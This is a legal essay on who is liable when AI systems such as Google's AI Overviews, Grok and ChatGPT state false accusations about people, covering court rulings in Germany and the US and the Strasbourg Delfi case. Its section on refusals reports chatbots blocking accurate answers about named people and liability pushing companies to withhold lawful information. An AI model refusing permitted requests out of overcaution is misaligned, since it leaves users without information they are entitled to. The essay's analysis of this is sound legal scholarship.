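The court refused Google the EU's exemption for hosts because Google did more than store other people's content. The refusal may matter less here than it seems, since the court also noted that national courts can order even an exempt service to stop a violation. It would matter more if a victim claimed damages.

The court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight. It reasoned that an opinion generated by a model is the result of an algorithm and does not express a conviction that anyone at Google has formed. The court regarded the Overviews mainly as part of Google's business. It cited Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights in general terms but did not cite Delfi. Its reasoning on liability rests on German case law.

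Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary. The theory is less strict than it first appears. In paragraph 45 of LG München I, the court accepted that Google might have to check an Overview only after someone points out that it may be unlawful. It did not need to decide this, since the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The court clearly rejected the further condition that the violation be obvious. A later court could therefore follow the judgment and still make notice a condition of liability.

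The publishers won only in part. The court refused to forbid a statement that they worked with a certain debt collection company, because such cooperation is not damaging in itself and they had not shown that the statement was false. It also refused to forbid a sentence about dubious selling and debt collection, because the sentence appeared in neither Overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. The publishers had to pay a fifth of the court costs. They had not asked for damages, and Google faces fines of up to €250,000 only if it breaches the injunction.

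On 12 June Google announced that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company told the technology site The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how Overviews work in general, but it did not explain how it would distinguish the two (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). No outcome seems to have been reported by early December 2026. An appeal in interim proceedings ends at the Higher Regional Court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on the question only if someone brought an ordinary lawsuit.

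### Berlin, Hamburg and Hamm

A court in Berlin took the opposite view of AI Overviews within days. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court regarded them as a "new search result format" that brings together content from other websites. The case was a trademark dispute about perfumes, so the court did not have to decide who is liable for a false accusation. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), both cases nevertheless raise the same core question of when a platform must treat the output of an AI feature as its own statement. If the answer depends on how far a summary departs from its sources, both courts could be right about the texts in front of them, but if it depends on what kind of product an Overview is, they disagree.

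The Hamburg Regional Court had already issued an interim injunction against xAI in September 2025, under the general law protecting reputation. xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly from its own account on X, had stated that Campact, a German campaign organisation funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by letting it appear on Grok's account. The case was easier than the one in Munich because a post under the chatbot's own name looks like a statement by the account holder, and there were no search results to confuse it with.

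The Higher Regional Court in Hamm has ruled on a medical practice's chatbot, but under the law on misleading advertising, which protects customers and competitors. A business's advertising is normally its own speech, so the ruling is of limited help in cases where a model defames an outsider.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American ruling on the merits of an AI defamation claim was in favour of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a news site about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. After further prompting, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio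 host, of embezzling its money as its treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had held neither post, and the complaint did not mention him. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence.

The court first held that the text was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had shown him a message that it could not open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had the real complaint and did not believe the accusation.

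The court then held that Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI's expert testified about the company's efforts to reduce errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut him. Walters argued in effect that it was careless to release a model that OpenAI knew would sometimes invent facts. The court replied that accepting this argument would impose liability without fault.

Walters also lost because the court considered him a public figure. Under the US Constitution, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters pointed out that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

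The court's last ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and the court found no basis for presuming one. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Several of these grounds depend on Riehl being an unusual reader. Someone who asks a chatbot about a prospective employee may have no document to compare the answer with and no reason to doubt it. The ruling on negligence applies more widely, because every developer knows that its models make mistakes. But Walters never told OpenAI about the error before suing, so the court did not have to decide what a developer must do once it knows of a specific falsehood. The case also differs from the Munich one partly because Walters had to prove fault to get money, while the publishers did not need to prove it to make Google stop.

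### Starbuck, Wolf River Electric and other suits

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has a better record of complaints. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) in Delaware refused on 24 July to dismiss his claim. Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he raped a minor, was convicted of assault and took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

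According to Starbuck, he first alerted Google publicly in December 2023, when its earlier chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day, but wrote two months later that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He sent Google written complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements. As Adams explains, the Bard statements matter only as possible evidence of what Google knew, and Starbuck is not seeking damages for them, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents them as part of what Google may be liable for.

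Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, had not shown actual malice and had not properly alleged damage. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. Google objected that he could hardly call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its statements about itself. Adams agreed to credit those statements for now because nobody had yet produced evidence about what information the system has about itself. Chatbots often invent such details when pressed, so these allegations may well fail once Google's records are examined.

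The two written complaints are better evidence. If they named the false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, Google's failure to act could help to prove actual malice. Adams distinguished Walters partly on this point, and partly because the Georgia court had evidence of which warnings the user saw, while she had none. Google conceded for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are ultimately viable. The parties will next exchange evidence. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot's statements about the Capitol attack, but that case settled in August 2025 without a ruling.

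Wolf River Electric, a solar installation company in Minnesota, may offer a clearer test. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and it is seeking more than $100 million. If the courts treat it as a private figure, it will have to prove negligence but not actual malice. Unlike Walters, it can point to readers who apparently believed the AI. Google moved the case to federal court, and the parties disputed whether it belonged there. No court had ruled on liability by late 2025.

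In another early case, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft because Bing had combined information about him with information about a man of nearly the same name who had been convicted of a terrorism offence. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent Battle's claim to arbitration, out of public view.

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 does not protect a service for information that it is even partly responsible for creating. When ChatGPT accused Walters of embezzlement, the accusation came from neither Riehl nor the complaint he asked about. The argument against immunity is that OpenAI's model composed the accusation, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for creating it.

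During the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in Gonzalez v. Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI goes beyond selecting and digesting other people's content when it generates poetry or polemics, and that Section 230 would not protect this output. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two legislators who wrote the provision, have also said that it does not cover generated text, though neither their view nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

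Defenders of immunity answer that a model adds nothing of its own, because it calculates a likely sequence of words from other people's texts in response to a user's request, and that the company running it has no view about Mark Walters. They can draw on older cases in which courts protected automated rearrangement even though it created a false impression. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), Google's preview of a search result put the words "indecency with a child" from one court case next to the name of a man involved in another. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed text from someone else's page. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), another appeals court extended the immunity to map pins that Google had generated from false addresses supplied by fraudulent locksmiths.

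These cases help a company most when its model accurately summarises a defamatory article, because the accusation comes from the article and the model has changed little except the wording. They also give Microsoft an argument in Battle, since each half of the Bing text was true of somebody. But in O'Kroley every word on the screen came from the linked page, and in Marshall's Locksmith the falsehood came from the locksmiths. A model that invents an embezzlement has itself contributed what makes the text unlawful, and under the Roommates.com test a service that does this loses its immunity. This holds even though the model learned its vocabulary from other people, as every human author does. On the wording of the statute, the case against immunity is clearly stronger for invented facts than for summaries, where it is open to real dispute.

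No American court seems to have decided whether Section 230 applies to an AI defamation claim. OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters, and Google did not raise it in its motion against Starbuck.

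## Where the analogy from reader comments to AI outputs holds and where it fails

Few authors writing about AI seem to cite Delfi, and those who do cite it do not use it to work out who is liable for a false AI output. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) asks whether constitutions protect what AI models generate. A footnote cites Delfi, along with MTE, Pihl and Sanchez, to support the general remark that rules on intermediaries' liability affect freedom of expression. *LLMs as media technology* (Bouché, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) argues that Article 10 protects the press when it uses language models. It warns against one-sided fears of a new medium, quoting the Delfi dissent, in which Sajó and Tsotsoria complained that the majority treated the internet mainly as a danger.

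The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not cite Delfi. It cites Sanchez in a passage on AI output that goes directly onto social media, and notes that the Strasbourg court had not yet ruled on generative AI. The Munich court also decided the case on Google's Overviews without relying on Delfi, so the analogy still has to be worked out.

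Suppose a landlord asks a commercial chatbot about a woman who wants to rent his flat, and the chatbot replies that she was convicted of fraud in 2019. This is false, and the claim does not appear on any web page. The landlord believes the answer and lets the flat to someone else. A national court orders the company that runs the chatbot to compensate her, and the company complains to the European Court of Human Rights, as Delfi did, that the order violates Article 10.

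### Why the company's position is weaker than Delfi's

Delfi could point to the readers who had written the comments. When a landlord asks a chatbot about someone and it produces a sentence about a conviction, the landlord has only asked a question, and nobody else wrote the sentence. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) quotes Philipp Hacker and colleagues' observation that users request information from a language model and can hardly be said to provide it. The paper also reports a consensus among scholars that AI companies should not have a platform's defences. Bassini is less sure, but he too describes the output as "something more like their own product".

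If the sentence is the company's own statement, the woman has little need to rely on Delfi, because the Strasbourg court has long allowed states to hold publishers liable for their own false statements of fact. The court gives more protection to journalists who check their facts and report in good faith on matters of public interest. A company that checked nothing would struggle to claim that protection, and a private person's application for a flat is not a matter of public interest.

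She also has nobody else to sue, unless the landlord repeats the accusation. Delfi's commenters existed, though L. had trouble tracing them. Even when someone has repeated a model's false statement, suing that person may achieve little. A clickbait site called The Enlightened Mindset quoted Binns on whether robots could replace film actors. He had never spoken to the site, and it named the wrong university as his. Binns and Edwards assume a language model generated the quotation. The site would be liable as its publisher, but its owners may be abroad, hard to identify and without money, and a judgment against them would not stop the model from generating the quotation again.

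The company's economic interest is at least as strong as Delfi's, because answering questions is the service it sells. But this factor deserves little weight, because Index was also a commercial portal and still won its case.

Control is harder to compare. According to the Council of Europe, companies shape a model by choosing its training data, training it to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, adding filters, and building it into a product, which may look up sources before it answers. Many of these choices affect how often the model invents a criminal conviction. Delfi had no comparable influence on what its readers wrote. But it could permanently delete any comment, while an AI company cannot reliably prevent a particular sentence from appearing again.

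In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), the English High Court accepted a similar defence from Google, whose search extracts had attached words such as "scam" to a training company's courses. Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher, even after it knew of the complaint. Software had produced the extracts without human review, and Google had no simple way to keep the words from ever reappearing.

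Binns and Edwards doubt that this English ruling should extend to chatbots. They call the belief that algorithms act on their own the "automation fallacy", because companies design and tune them for profit. An Australian court rejected the ruling because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them". The English Court of Appeal later held that Google, as a host, could become a publisher once it had notice of a libel.

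The Australian reasoning does not quite fit a chatbot, since nobody intends it to invent criminal convictions. But the company released the model knowing that some of its answers about people would be false. Even if the company cannot predict each error, it has considerable influence over how often they occur, and a court can reasonably ask what it did to make them rarer.

### What Delfi's reasoning does not cover

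The comments about L. in Delfi included a call to lynch him, which was clearly unlawful from its wording alone. An AI output such as "A court convicted her of fraud in 2019" is lawful if it is true, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false. It is therefore not clearly unlawful in Delfi's sense, and the duty in paragraph 159 to act without notice does not cover it. A state that wanted to hold the AI company liable before anyone complained would need another justification, most obviously that the statement is the company's own.

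One reason for limiting Delfi to clearly unlawful comments is weaker for AI outputs. A portal cannot investigate every accusation its readers make, but an AI company can check whether its model had a source, as the Munich court pointed out about Overviews. If the chatbot relied only on its training, there is no page to compare with its output, but the company can train the model not to state that a private person has a conviction unless it has found a source. These measures would sometimes fail, and they would not catch a false accusation that the model had copied accurately from a newspaper. Still, detecting that an accusation has no source is much easier than establishing that it is false.

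The company could also object that it could not have foreseen this sentence. Delfi's staff had six weeks to notice the comments on their own pages, but nobody at the AI company had a similar chance to notice a sentence in one customer's conversation. The company did know that its model sometimes invents crimes, but the Georgia court in Walters refused to treat that general knowledge as negligence. The remark in MTE about excessive forethought also helps the company.

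But MTE concerned rude opinions from independent people, while a model's tendency to invent facts is a known defect in the company's own product. The objection is also much weaker once the woman has told the company about the specific falsehood.

The audiences also differ, since everyone could read the comments about L., while only the landlord read the answer about her. In many legal systems, a defamatory statement needs only one reader besides the victim, so the size of the audience affects the harm more than whether there is a claim. The audience can still matter under the Convention because Article 8 protects reputation only against attacks of a certain seriousness, as the European Court of Human Rights recalled in Delfi. An answer that causes someone to lose a home is probably serious enough, but one that its only reader quickly found to be false, as Riehl did in Walters, may not be.

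The small audience also makes notice and take-down less useful to the victim. Any reader of Delfi could flag a comment, and L. could find the comments himself. The woman may never learn why she lost the flat, and the landlord has no reason to report an answer he believes. The Council of Europe uses the phrase "audience of one" for information that a model tailors to a single user. It is concerned that people will lose a shared basis for public debate, but the same isolation also hides false statements from the people they harm.

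Bassini nevertheless thinks a notice system may suit AI better than direct liability. Drawing on Hacker and colleagues, he describes a procedure in which users and trusted flaggers (organisations officially recognised for reporting illegal content) report bad outputs, and engineers then correct the model. He fears that strict liability would deter start-ups, which are less able than large companies to afford lawsuits. His proposal would work reasonably well for public figures, who are likely to hear what chatbots generate about them, but it would do much less for a private person who does not know there is anything to report.

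If she does complain, the company cannot remove the accusation the way Delfi removed the comments. Even if it deleted the landlord's conversation, the model might generate the same accusation in different words for the next landlord. A fair equivalent of prompt removal would be for the company to test the model with similar questions, correct what it can and check again later. How long the accusation keeps appearing after the complaint would then matter much as the six weeks did in Delfi.

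Because Delfi had to pay so little, the judgment would support a modest award to the woman as proportionate, but not a sum like the one Wolf River is seeking from Google. In Tolstoy Miloslavsky v. the United Kingdom (1995), the Strasbourg court held that a libel award of £1.5 million violated Article 10, partly because English law at the time had too few safeguards against excessive awards.

### Outputs to which someone else contributes

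Delfi is more useful when someone other than the company supplied the accusation. Suppose a news portal uses a model to summarise the comments under its articles, and the summary repeats threats that commenters made against someone. Paragraph 159 applies almost unchanged, because the portal invited the comments, profits from them and chose the software, and the threats are clearly unlawful.

If the comments accuse someone of fraud, the wording of the summary matters. In English law, as Binns and Edwards explain, a person who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. The Strasbourg court was more cautious in Magyar Jeti Zrt v. Hungary (2018), where a news site had linked to an interview containing a defamatory claim. The judges asked whether the site had endorsed the claim, repeated it without endorsing it or merely linked to it, whether it could have known that the claim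 was unlawful, and whether it had acted in good faith. These questions suit AI summaries. A summary that says "Several readers accuse her of fraud" reports what other people wrote, while one that says "She committed fraud" states their accusation as fact.

A user can also provoke the output. If a man tells a chatbot to write a post accusing his neighbour of fraud and then publishes it on a social network, the neighbour can sue him, and the network is in roughly Delfi's position. The AI company is more like the maker of a word processor, except that its model could have refused. The company is more involved when the chatbot itself posts the text publicly, as Grok does on X. A court could then follow the idea of shared liability in Sanchez and consider both what the user demanded and what the company did to prevent such posts.

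Some companies let users build chatbots by giving a model a name, a personality and instructions. Someone could instruct one to urge everyone who uses it to attack a particular neighbour. The company stores those instructions much as Delfi stored comments, and it can take the bot down. Since the instructions are clearly unlawful, a state could probably make a large company liable for leaving them up, even if nobody complained. Instructions to accuse the neighbour of fraud would be harder to judge, just as a reader's comment would be. If the instructions were harmless and the model invented the accusation, the person who built the bot contributed nothing to it, and the company is in the same position as it was with the landlord.

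The business that runs a model may not have developed it. A letting agency, for example, can download a publicly released model and run it on its own computers. The developer never sees the conversations and cannot filter them. Delfi's reasoning about control therefore supports holding the agency liable, since it chose the model and wrote its instructions. If the agency instead pays to use a model on the developer's servers, both may be able to filter the answers, and a court would have to decide which was better placed to prevent the error.

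### Refusals as a form of collateral censorship

In Balkin's account, collateral censorship occurs when a company suppresses someone else's speech for fear of liability. A chatbot that declines to discuss somebody's criminal record silences no human author, though it does leave the user without an answer. The company's incentives are still much the same as those the Delfi dissenters described. If it must pay for false accusations and loses almost nothing by withholding true ones, it will tend to withhold both. A tenant who asks about her future landlord may then not learn of his fraud conviction, even though newspapers reported it.

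ChatGPT's output falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Its output also stated, apparently without any basis, that Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had committed sexual harassment. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write either man's name. This filter presumably prevented further false accusations, but it also kept users from getting accurate answers about both men and anyone who shared their names.

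The Council of Europe warns that badly designed filters could, in the worst case, become a form of censorship. It says harm is particularly likely when filters work without human oversight and miss context such as parody. It gives no figures on how often models refuse lawful requests, so it is hard to tell how large the problem is or how much of it is due to fear of lawsuits.

The Delfi majority would probably reply that people can find the information elsewhere. Court records and newspapers remain available, but this argument weakens as more people rely on chatbots to find things. Bouché and colleagues point out that the Strasbourg court has not accepted that the existence of older media is enough to justify restricting a newer medium.

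AI companies want their models to answer because customers generally dislike refusals, and defenders of liability could add this to their case. But a company loses hardly any customers by refusing to discuss one obscure person.

Liability might lead AI companies to source their answers better rather than refuse to answer, because they have more options than a news portal does. Delfi could only keep a comment or delete it, whereas a chatbot can name the newspaper that reported a conviction, link to the article, or tell the user that it found no record of one. But if courts hold a company liable even when its model accurately attributes an accusation to a reputable source, refusing will still be the safest choice.

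### Whether Article 10 protects AI output at all

The argument about refusals assumes that Article 10 protects what chatbots generate, and lawyers disagree about this. Article 10 gives "everyone" the right to receive and impart information. Katja de Vries, whose work Bassini discusses, argues that an AI system cannot hold this right, because only the victim of a violation can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The company behind a chatbot is a legal person and can have rights under Article 10, but the Munich judges gave Google's rights little weight.

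Bassini and de Vries start from the user's right to receive information. In Cengiz v. Turkey (2015), a Turkish court had blocked all of YouTube because of ten web pages. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of law professors who used the site, although the order was not directed at them. By the same reasoning, a state that restricts what chatbots may answer would have to justify the restriction to the chatbots' users. Bassini adds that a state could still prohibit defamatory outputs.

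Bouché and colleagues argue more narrowly that a state must justify interfering with a newspaper's use of a language model, because Article 10 protects the means by which the press gathers and spreads information as well as the content. This argument would help Delfi if it used a model to draft its articles, but it would do little for a company whose chatbot answers a landlord.

The Council of Europe describes the matter as "still debated" and suggests criteria that include how far a person directed the output, which design choices lay behind it, what human expression it conveys and how closely it follows the user's intention. These criteria favour an essay written with a chatbot's help over a criminal conviction that the chatbot invents. The Council adds that it is not advocating anything like human rights for AI-generated content.

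American courts face the same dispute under the First Amendment. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) recounts how the company behind a companion chatbot invoked the amendment when a family sued over a teenage user's suicide. In May 2025 the judge let the company rely on its users' rights but declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Binns and Edwards argue that if automated output has enough meaning to deserve constitutional protection, it is hard to deny that the output can damage a reputation, a point that also applies in Europe.

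If Article 10 does not protect AI output, a state can impose liability for it without relying on Delfi, and the limits in paragraph 159 do not matter. If Article 10 protects the output for the sake of users, the state must show that the liability is proportionate. That should not be difficult for the false statement about the woman, since the landlord gained nothing from receiving it. Proportionality would be harder to show for a rule so strict that chatbots stopped reporting real convictions.
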